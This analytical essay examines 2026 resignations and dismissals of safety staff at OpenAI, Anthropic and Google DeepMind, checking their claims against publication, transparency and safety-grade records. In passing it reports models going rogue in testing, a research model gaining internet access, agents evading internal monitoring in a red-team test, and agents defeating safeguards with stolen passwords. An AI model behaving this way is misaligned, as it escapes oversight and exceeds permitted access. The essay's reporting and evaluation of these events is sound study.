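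He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, and that Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful.

Coxon later told New York Magazine what had convinced him to leave, according to 虎嗅网's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), which summarises the magazine's interviews in Chinese. He had talked to Anthropic's research leaders about their plans for the next year. Some of them no longer expected governments to regulate AI in time, and had even less hope of international cooperation. Coxon had assumed that society would take superintelligence seriously once it came close. He was also frightened of the models he would soon be helping to train, because they might come up with research ideas as good as a human's and then need little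 supervision.

Anthropic's reason for racing is not absurd, but it depends on how much one more competitor speeds up the others. Suppose a careful lab puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if it stays out and a careless rival builds superintelligence. If the careful lab joins, both have to hurry, and the chance becomes 25% if the rival wins and 15% if the careful lab wins. Joining then reduces the danger only if the careful lab wins more than half the time. If its presence does not make anyone hurry, joining always helps. Nobody knows the real numbers, and people who work at a lab have an obvious reason to prefer the assumption that joining makes no one hurry.

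Coxon's post is sincere but not very specific. BNN Bloomberg's *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) reports that he decided to leave the industry, so he was not promoting a competitor. He also left two months before Anthropic's listing, though after four months in the job he had probably earned few shares. He did not name a test Anthropic had skipped or a safety project it had refused to fund. His charge is mostly about competition. He said that Anthropic's staff raced because they feared worse rivals, which is not quite the same as racing for revenue.

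Anthropic did not immediately respond to reporters. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the company's earlier statement that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Within weeks, Dario Amodei was calling for the whole industry to slow down. This is close to conceding that the pace was too fast while denying that Anthropic could safely fix it alone.

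### The colleagues who agreed and stayed

Lichtenberg compares the 100 million views of Coxon's post with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's in 2024 and about a million for Mrinank Sharma's in February. But Leike was better placed to know, because he was describing a shortage of chips on the team he had led.

Someone who knows nothing about Anthropic is about as likely to share a false account of it as a true one. If each share has a likelihood ratio of 1, a hundred million shares together also have a ratio of 1. A colleague at Anthropic can compare the account with what they have seen. If one in five such colleagues would publicly support a true criticism and one in fifty would support a false one, a single endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 10.

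Three safety researchers who stayed at Anthropic supported Coxon: Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science; Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team; and Joe Benton, who called the account "broadly accurate". Their endorsements are not fully independent evidence, because they work in the same field and were responding to the same post.

They also differed in what they endorsed. Hubinger confirmed that people at Anthropic really believe AI could kill everyone, and put the chance above 10% within ten years. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for making a superintelligent system obey its creators and was not clearly on track to find one. But he wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" and that the risk from current models was low, which is hard to reconcile with Coxon's charge of irresponsibility.

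In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, machine-learning researchers typically gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when asked about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's 10% is therefore not a sign that something had recently gone wrong at Anthropic. His statement about the missing plan is more useful, because he leads the team that would have to write it.

Marks gave the most direct evidence of commercial pressure. Writing in a personal capacity, he said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that more senior employees are more concerned. He had more to lose by saying so than Coxon did, because he still worked at the lab.

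Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote on 11 September that he was "quite unhappy" with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI dismissed him less than three weeks later. Criticizing an employer publicly was still probably less risky at AI labs than at most companies, because the labs let researchers argue in public.

Hours before Coxon's post, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote, "For the first time, I am asking myself if things are moving too fast", according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). His warning therefore can't have been a reaction to Coxon. Clark said he wasn't sure, but he worked for a different company and was responsible for capabilities as well, so his doubt adds a little fairly independent support.

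### Robinson and the nuclear comparison

On 3 October, David Robinson explained in an essay for The Atlantic why he had resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. He had led the drafting of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, and had been responsible for the safety reports on twelve major model releases.

Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). It releases a product, finds out what goes wrong and adds protection. He argued that some failures are inevitable with this method, and that they become more serious as models become more capable. He gave the example of OpenAI's failure to stop its models from going rogue during testing.

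The method works while failures are easy to fix. If each release has a 5% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one serious failure in twelve releases is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. A company can accept that risk when a serious failure means an apology and a software update, but not when one failure could be irreversible.

Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, which plan slowly and have several layers of backup so that an ordinary human mistake does not cause a disaster. If three independent safeguards each fail one time in 100, all three fail together one time in a million. He wrote that AI companies do not know how to work like this, "but other people do".

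The comparison is weakened by its one-in-a-million figure, which assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Unlike a faulty pump in a power plant, an AI agent can look for ways around the remaining safeguards, for example by trying a stolen password on every system it can reach. If there is even a one-in-1,000 chance that something defeats all three safeguards at once, the combined failure rate is about one in 1,000, however good each safeguard is. Power plants also repeat known designs, while a lab builds something new each time. These differences are reasons for more caution than Robinson's model suggests, but they also make it less clear that nuclear engineers could provide it.

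In the most damaging part of the essay, Robinson wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking the care he thought necessary. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but said they were so busy with the next launch that they had little time to consider fundamental changes. Mark Chen had already told staff in July that faster releases made safety harder to coordinate. Robinson and OpenAI therefore agreed about the pace but disagreed about whether the company was coping with it.

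OpenAI responded that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, but none of these measures addresses the launch schedule.

OpenAI's best defence was that, a few days earlier, it had cancelled the release of a model called Astra 6.1 because the model was unreliable and often ignored instructions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). A company that cared only about its schedule would have released it. But OpenAI still kept to its schedule by launching an update of a different model at its developer conference on 29 September.

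Robinson's essay is stronger evidence about commercial pressure than Coxon's post, because Robinson had worked on the releases he criticised and could see how much time safety staff had for each. However, he did not name a report he had to rush or a warning that managers ignored.

### The dismissals of 1 October

On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three people, whom The Wall Street Journal named as Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine it. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team and, according to a letter the three later published, had coined the term "pacing".

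| Person | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the person | The person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared them, and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked; she opened the message by mistake and told the executive within minutes |

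OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and later described a pattern of misconduct that went beyond contact with an outside evaluator. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) also quotes an internal memo from an unnamed research leader, who wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". OpenAI has not said publicly which policies the three broke or what information was involved.

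In their letter, published on 8 October, the three researchers denied leaking to The Information, which had reported that OpenAI's newest models were harder to monitor. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

Pachocki signed the pacing letter and is still OpenAI's chief scientist, so the company does not dismiss everyone who speaks up. The narrower accusation, that it punished close contact with outside evaluators, is more plausible, since two of the three say OpenAI gave them this reason. Both sides could also be honest. The letter says that internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). Korbak may have thought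 he was following the rules while his managers thought he had broken them. Written reasons would help settle this, but Korbak says he received none.

Unlike a resignation, a dismissal is not evidence of the person's sincerity, because the employer made the decision. The person has good reason to prefer an honourable explanation, and the company has a similar reason to prefer an unremarkable one. A dismissal can be strong evidence of a company's priorities, but only if outsiders can find out why it happened, for example by checking whether other people did the same thing and kept their jobs.

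The dismissals affect colleagues in the same way whatever OpenAI's motive. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the letter's claim that abrupt dismissals "are chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". Even if OpenAI had excellent grounds, staff who do not know them cannot tell which conversations are safe. Readers should therefore give more weight to public criticism from OpenAI's staff after 1 October than they did before, and less to their silence. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives later asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers.

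### Staying to argue

Some researchers believe they achieved more by staying. Curi reports that Greg Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that OpenAI researchers had criticised. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting state regulation to supporting some of it. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits.

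OpenAI gives a different explanation. A spokesperson said the company debates a lot internally, but its policy positions ultimately depend on what it sees in its own technology and how fast that is advancing. Curi's sources add that executives had begun to think some regulation was inevitable and wanted to shape it. If they are right, OpenAI would have supported some bills even if its researchers had said nothing.

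The cancelled donation is the better example of staff influence. Researchers had specifically criticised the group receiving the money, and nothing OpenAI learned about its models would explain why Brockman stopped funding it. But AI had also become unpopular with voters by then, which gave him another reason to stop.

Hirschman's distinction between leaving and complaining is less sharp here, because complaints work better when the person making them could leave. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep their best researchers. Only researchers whom the company would struggle to replace have this leverage, and even theirs is limited, because a company loses much more by refusing a government customer than by supporting a state bill. Alex Turner had tried to use the same leverage at Google DeepMind in the spring, and Google signed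 its Pentagon contract anyway.

The New York Magazine article, published on 5 October, is mostly about people who had argued inside their labs without success. It draws on interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind who had left in different years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who put his OpenAI shares at risk to speak, recalled that the company's leaders were good at listening to everyone and saying they agreed, but then did nothing. Labs usually defend themselves by saying they must first gain power and credibility so that they can do good later. Kokotajlo called this a moral debt, and a company can keep putting off that good work as long as it has competitors.

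Jeff Wu's account is especially useful because he worked at both companies. He spent six years at OpenAI, partly on the superalignment team, moved to Anthropic in 2024 and has since left. According to Wu, OpenAI stressed the benefits of AI and so had to play down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic stressed the risks and needed to believe that its competitors were bad. In his account, both companies concluded that they should build more powerful models.

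Others had different concerns. Pamela Mishkin, who had led economic research at OpenAI, thought the debates about extinction and bias left too little room for the economic shock in between. Miles Brundage had founded AVERI, which aims to audit AI companies, because he did not want them to audit themselves.

These eight people are not representative of everyone who left. But Coxon and Wu describe Anthropic's reasoning in nearly the same way, and neither had much to gain from the other's account. Many of the eight knew about the dangers before they joined, and they left because they no longer trusted their leaders to respond to those dangers.

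Axios reported in November that dozens of employees who had stayed were alarmed. Their alarm is notable because Anthropic's listing that month had given its staff a large financial reason for optimism. In response to the report, Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the technology, argued in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* (2026) that chief executives with "enormous financial conflicts of interest" should not decide whether to release a model.

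### What followed the protests and what they caused

The labs changed several practices that autumn, but the order of events only partly supports crediting the people who protested.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Hugging Face attack; pacing letter |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 12 September | Altman promises outside evaluators more access, following Anthropic |
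| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| 1 October | OpenAI confirms the three dismissals |
| 3 October | Robinson's essay appears |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces employee-like access for six METR staff |
| Mid-November | OpenAI announces agreements with four outside assessors |

Technical failures explain the timing of the August and September pauses better than protests do. The August pause came before Coxon resigned, so his post cannot have caused it. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) attributes the September pause to a research model that had gained limited internet access. Robinson's essay appeared after that pause had ended.

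The failures also helped cause the protests. NPR reports that the Hugging Face attack contributed to Coxon's resignation. When one event leads to both resignations and reforms, the reforms will tend to follow the resignations even if the resignations did not cause them. Regulators also added pressure, and by the end of September the Federal Trade Commission was reportedly investigating safety practices at both companies.

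The protests probably had more influence on access for evaluators. Altman made his promise four days after Coxon's post, while public attention was at its height, and no technical fault required him to make it that week. But Anthropic had acted first, and OpenAI had already let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examine records of the Hugging Face attack. Coxon may have led OpenAI to decide sooner than it otherwise would have.

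The three dismissed researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their case to end its work with METR or restrict what auditors could see. OpenAI kept working with METR, naming it in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) as one of its four assessors, along with Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it could not veto METR's reports but could require narrow redactions.

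Giving outside researchers access to a lab's systems can produce better evidence than a resignation. In October METR (2026) published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, the result of three weeks of testing by one of its researchers and one from Redwood. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and they found that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. Coxon and Robinson had described a company moving too fast to be careful, while METR identified a specific missing safeguard that OpenAI could add. OpenAI says it now monitors every reinforcement learning run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

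## What publication and safety-research records show

People who left AI labs have said that the labs publish less, give long-term safety research too few resources and release models too fast. Outsiders can check some of these claims without relying on the people who left. Conferences list who wrote each paper they accept, companies disclose some facts about their models, and independent groups count safety papers and grade labs' safety rules. Because these records cover only what a lab makes public, they are a better test of complaints about openness than of complaints that safety researchers get too few chips.

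### Company papers at conferences

Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, studied 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. They had a language model record whether any author of each paper worked in industry, and which of seven kinds of information that help others repeat an experiment, such as code, data and hardware, the paper gave. The model got the authors' affiliation right 96% of the time in a sample of 160 papers that the researchers labelled by hand.

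The share of papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell noticeably. Companies did not necessarily publish fewer papers, because the field was growing fast. The study includes 6,616 papers from 2021 and 12,026 from 2024, so the number with an industry author fell only if industry's share dropped by more than 45% from its 2021 level.

Industry papers also became better documented. Since 2018 they have mostly given more of the seven kinds of information than purely academic papers. Coakley and colleagues suggest that the papers companies still publish may be essentially academic work, with code that no longer gives them an advantage, so better documentation may not mean that companies have become more open.

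Suppose a lab publishes 100 papers a year and releases the code for 60 of them, and the other 40 are closer to its products. If it stops publishing 30 of those 40, the share of its published papers with code rises from 60% to 86%, even though the lab releases no more code and outsiders can read 30 fewer papers.

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) searched for company names in the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten conferences, published between 1998 and 2022. The share with industry funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020, then fell by 14% in relative terms, to about 9% in 2022. These figures are a lower bound, since authors sometimes forget to name a funder. Company employees may also see no reason to thank their employer, so the figures may reflect companies' support for university research more than the output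 of their own labs.

Both studies date the start of the decline to before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the race that followed cannot have started it, though it may have prolonged it. Gnewuch and Ruas mention cost-cutting as a possible cause, along with the pandemic, which got researchers used to posting papers online without waiting for a conference.

Conference counts also miss much of what companies publish elsewhere. Meta posted its Llama report on a preprint server, and OpenAI posted its GPT-4 report on its own website. A lab that switches from conferences to its website may publish as much as before, but no independent reviewer will have asked it for missing details.

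Industry-funded papers remained influential as their share fell. Recent papers with industry funding had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for those with public or charitable funding and 10 for those with no declared funding. Counting the missing papers may therefore understate what other researchers lose when a company stops publishing.

### Researchers who move from universities to companies

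*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 study in which Jurowetzki and colleagues examined 143,000 AI researchers and 1.7 million papers from 2000 to 2021. Moves from universities to industry became more common over that period. The longer researchers spent in industry, the less cited, less novel and less disruptive their published work became. Disruptive work makes earlier approaches obsolete instead of extending them, as most research does.

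Industry-funded papers can have high citation counts even if researchers are cited less after they move to companies. For example, a researcher whose papers averaged 200 citations at a university and 120 at a company would be less influential than before, but still cited far more than most academics.

The study supports the complaint that companies steer scientists towards safer ideas, but secrecy would produce the same result. If a company keeps its researchers' most original work for its products, their published papers will look less original even if the quality of the research hasn't changed. In both cases, fewer original ideas reach outsiders. The data compare industry with universities and end in 2021, so they can't show whether AI labs have become more restrictive since ChatGPT.

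### What companies disclose about their models

Besides publishing papers, companies can be open by disclosing information about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much 13 companies disclose about their main models. It uses 100 indicators and gives a company a point for each one on which it disclosed enough. Of these, 34 cover the data, labour and computing that went into the model, 30 cover the model itself and its testing, and 36 cover how people use it and with what effects. Companies could submit a report on themselves, and the researchers used public sources for those that did not.

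One indicator covers how a company divides its compute among the teams that build and release the model. If companies published this kind of information, disputes such as Jan Leike's at OpenAI would be much easier to judge, but training compute is one of the subjects they disclose least about.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. IBM came first with 95. The table shows some of the companies with the best-known departures, with exact scores from Aigazine and model names from Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

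| Company | Model | Score in 2025 | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | −6 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | −29 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 | Not scored in 2024 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 18 | −37 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 | Not scored in 2024 |

The drop in the average score exaggerates the change. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers changed the indicators in 2025 and made several harder to satisfy. They also added four companies, which scored poorly. The other nine companies averaged about 49, so the newcomers account for roughly half of the fall.

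The differences between companies are more informative, since all of them faced the same new indicators. Compared with Google or Anthropic, OpenAI lost more than twice as many points and Meta lost about five times as many. Among the six companies scored in every edition, Meta and OpenAI went from the two most open in 2023 to the two least open in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Anthropic did not submit one in 2025, so its score may not reflect information it could have disclosed.

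Meta's score is striking because it released Llama 4 with open weights but disclosed little about how it made the model. Llama 4 appeared in April 2025, before Alexandr Wang's new lab existed and months before Yann LeCun decided to leave, so neither event can explain why Meta disclosed so little. By then, most of the original Llama authors had left, and a product group had been in charge of the language models for two years.

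Fear of competitors and lawsuits explains much of this secrecy better than safety does. Safety could justify withholding a detailed description that would help someone build a dangerous model, but many of the indicators cover subjects such as water use and the pay of people who prepare training data. Anthropic settled one copyright case over its training data for $1.5 billion, which gives every lab a reason to say less about the data it uses.

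Commercial pressure can also make a company more open. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which presumably want to know what they are buying. OpenAI and Meta have huge numbers of consumer users, few of whom will ask where the training data came from.

### Which safety subjects companies study

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. With the help of a language model, the researchers classified 1,178 papers as work on safety or reliability. They divided the credit for joint papers, so a company that employed two of a paper's four authors was credited with half a paper.

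By this measure, safety made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', so companies were not neglecting safety as a whole. They increasingly concentrated on making models behave as intended and testing them before release, and left research on bias, which Timnit Gebru's team at Google studied, mostly to universities.

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with particular risks:

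| Subject | Papers from five companies | Papers from six universities |
|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 1,527 | 3,578 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 24 | 28 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 |
| Behaviour, including flattery, persuasion and addiction | 6 | 16 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 5 | 16 |

The universities published 2.3 times as many papers overall. If both groups had the same interests, the companies would have about 12 papers on accuracy and 23 each on misinformation and medicine. They published twice that many on accuracy and fewer than half that many on the other two. This is consistent with companies favouring research on faults that annoy customers. But universities have medical schools, which could explain the gap in medicine, and a keyword search will miss some papers.

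The companies published very little on behaviour, about as much as would be expected for their size. Strauss and colleagues reported that no paper in either group dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Andrea Vallone's team inside OpenAI worked on closely related problems, and Zoë Hitzig later warned that advertising would reward flattery. Outsiders had hardly any published research to help them judge how serious these problems were.

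Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, because the companies have the best data on how people use AI and the most to lose by publishing evidence of harm. This is consistent with Tom Cunningham's complaint about economic research at OpenAI. But Strauss and colleagues also blame a preoccupation with catastrophic risk, which leads researchers towards the same work on model behaviour that helps a company sell its products. Because both motives favour the same work, a list of papers cannot show which one led to it.

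The same data give some independent support to scientists' complaints about Google DeepMind's publication rules. Published research declined somewhat across the institutions between 2023 and 2024, and particularly steeply at DeepMind. The decline there came after the 2023 rule that papers had to wait for products and before the press reported the stricter embargo. DeepMind also moved researchers to Gemini, which may have contributed indirectly, since they would have had less time to write papers even if nobody had blocked them.

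### Safety papers by lab

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes a newer and narrower count of safety research. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, counts technical research that could help prevent such harm. This includes studies of a model's inner workings and tests for dangerous abilities, but not papers on models making up facts. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, compiled the list up to July 2025, and the institute has continued it.

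| Lab | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| All four | 22 | 39 | 39 | 23 |

OpenAI published 12 safety papers in 2024, up from 2 in 2023, even though Leike, Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman left that year and it closed the superalignment team. These figures contradict the simple account that its safety output fell as those leaders left. If the underlying publication rate had been the same in both years, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about once in 80 times.

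Publication delay explains part of this. A project can easily take a year from first experiment to finished paper, so some of the 2024 papers must describe work done before the departures, probably some of it by people who had since left. But most of the research published in late 2025 and 2026 would have started after the superalignment team closed. OpenAI published nine safety papers in 2025 and was on course for about twelve in 2026. If its safety research had collapsed in May 2024, output should have fallen back towards the two papers of 2023.

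The smaller changes are weak evidence of any trend. Anthropic, which Leike and Schulman both joined in 2024, went from 11 papers to 20, but with numbers this low, two equally productive years would differ by at least that much about one time in seven. OpenAI's fall from 12 to 9 and DeepMind's from 11 to 9 are well within ordinary variation. The institute also took over the counting from Stein-Perlman halfway through 2025, and its staff may have judged borderline papers differently.

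The four labs together published as many safety papers in 2025 as in 2024. Anthropic published nine more and the other three published nine fewer between them, as one would expect if some safety research moved with the researchers. The field did not lose the work, but more of it depended on one company.

### What a count of papers leaves out

The labs also became much larger over these years. If each lab's research and engineering staff grew between 2024 and 2025 at the average rate in Zeki Data's figures, safety papers per technical employee fell by about 62% at OpenAI, 36% at DeepMind and 28% at Anthropic. Safety could therefore be a shrinking part of the company even at Anthropic, where the number of safety papers nearly doubled.

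These percentages do not show that the labs cut their safety teams. A company that hires a thousand engineers to run a popular product has fewer safety papers per employee, even if its safety team keeps the same staff and chips. Papers also vary widely in effort. One may take a single researcher three weeks, while another takes a team of twenty most of a year.

Secrecy can also hide good safety research. A lab that finds an easy way to make its model explain how to produce a pathogen should probably fix the problem before publishing the details, and may never publish them. Its count of published safety papers would then be lower because it acted responsibly. Caution of this kind is less likely to explain why a lab hasn't published a method for reading a model's internal reasoning, since other labs could use that method to make their own models safer.

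The share of a lab's chips and staff that goes to safety would be a better measure than papers. OpenAI's 20% pledge is the best-known figure for compute, but it does not show how much safety researchers received. Figures for safety funding outside the labs are easier to find. In February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research set up by the UK AI Security Institute. That is about five times the average OpenAI employee's stock pay. Google DeepMind's fund for outside safety researchers distributes between $5 million and $15 million a year. Both amounts are useful to a university group but tiny compared with the cost of training a leading model.

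### Grades and weaker promises

The AI Safety Index also grades companies on their conduct. Its July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. The institute's staff collected public documents, test results and press reports, and five of the companies answered a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six area grades.

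| Lab | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | D | B− |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | F | D+ |
| xAI | D | F | D− | F | D |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans and research for keeping control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. The experts thought even the best plans were inadequate. xAI's overall grade fell to an F in the first edition published after the last of its founders left. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and no safety papers in any year, so the founders' departures cannot have reduced its published safety research.

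The grades are informed opinions, and small changes in them mean little. The institute added two indicators and one expert after the winter edition, and either change could have moved OpenAI from a C+ to a C. Companies also receive credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A careful lab that disagreed with that call would lose marks for its opinion. Because most of the evidence is public, a company can also improve its grade by describing its safety work better without doing more of it.

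The wording of the companies' safety rules is stronger evidence. In the first version of its rules, Google DeepMind said that it "would put on hold further deployment or development" if a model became too dangerous for its safeguards. In the second version, it said only that it might do so, and it dropped the commitment from the third. Meta's original rules required it to stop developing a model that reached the most dangerous level. Under the April 2026 version, it would continue development with safeguards. OpenAI still promises to halt work on such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but since April 2025 it has reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection.

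In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause and cited competition as one reason. All four labs have now weakened their commitments, although they differ greatly in how many people they have lost and in what those people said. A shared pressure such as competition is therefore a more likely cause than the loss of particular safety leaders. These documents, which the companies wrote before Jacob Coxon resigned, also support his central claim that competition influences how much care the labs take.

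### The leavers' claims and the records

| Lab | Publication and disclosure | Safety papers | What leavers claimed | Do the records match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Transparency score down 14 points | Up sharply in 2024 and still well above 2023 | Products came before safety; publishing became harder | Yes on openness, no on the amount of safety research |
| Google DeepMind | Steep fall in papers from 2023 to 2024; transparency score down 6 | Down slightly from 2023 to 2025, then faster in early 2026 | Managers held papers back | Yes, though the count of safety papers is inconclusive |
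| Meta | Transparency score down 29 points | Few in any year | Researchers at FAIR lost freedom and influence | Partly, but the fall in transparency began before the 2025 reorganisation |
| Anthropic | Transparency score down 5 points | Up from 7 in 2023 to 20 in 2025 | Competition and other pressures overrode caution | Its weaker promise to pause supports them; paper counts do not test the claim |

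Safety research at OpenAI seems to have changed direction rather than shrunk. The Future of Life Institute ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, slightly ahead of two labs with the same letter grade, because it tests its models for a wider range of dangers and works with many outside testers. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had said in May 2024 that they would emphasise testing. Leike had complained that his team lacked chips for a more ambitious project, but a lab can refuse those chips and still publish many papers that need far less compute. However, OpenAI and Anthropic, which Leike joined, both received a D+ for existential safety, so even if OpenAI neglected the long-term problem, the experts did not think Anthropic was much better prepared for it.

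DeepMind's publication limits seem to have affected safety papers less than other research. The lab published seven safety papers in the first five months of 2026, a pace of about 17 for the year, which would be more than in any of the previous three years. Managers may approve safety papers more readily because these papers reveal less to competitors and improve the company's reputation. Alex Turner's resignation is also consistent with this pattern, since it was not about blocked research.

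Meta's former researchers have said little about safety, so there are few claims to compare with the company's low output. Their silence is not very reassuring, because the Future of Life Institute reports that Meta actively enforces a non-disparagement agreement. The institute raised Meta's grade partly because the company's new rules describe risks in more detail, although the same edition recorded that Meta had dropped its promise to stop.

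Anthropic has the highest grade and the most safety papers, yet several of its researchers publicly criticised it in September 2026. The grades predate that autumn, but even up-to-date grades would not refute the critics. Coxon objected to the race itself and did not say that Anthropic did too little safety research. A lab can publish more every year while its models improve even faster. Anthropic also attracts people who worry about AI and are more likely to protest when something alarms them, so the number of public protests at a lab may depend as much on whom it hires as on how it behaves.
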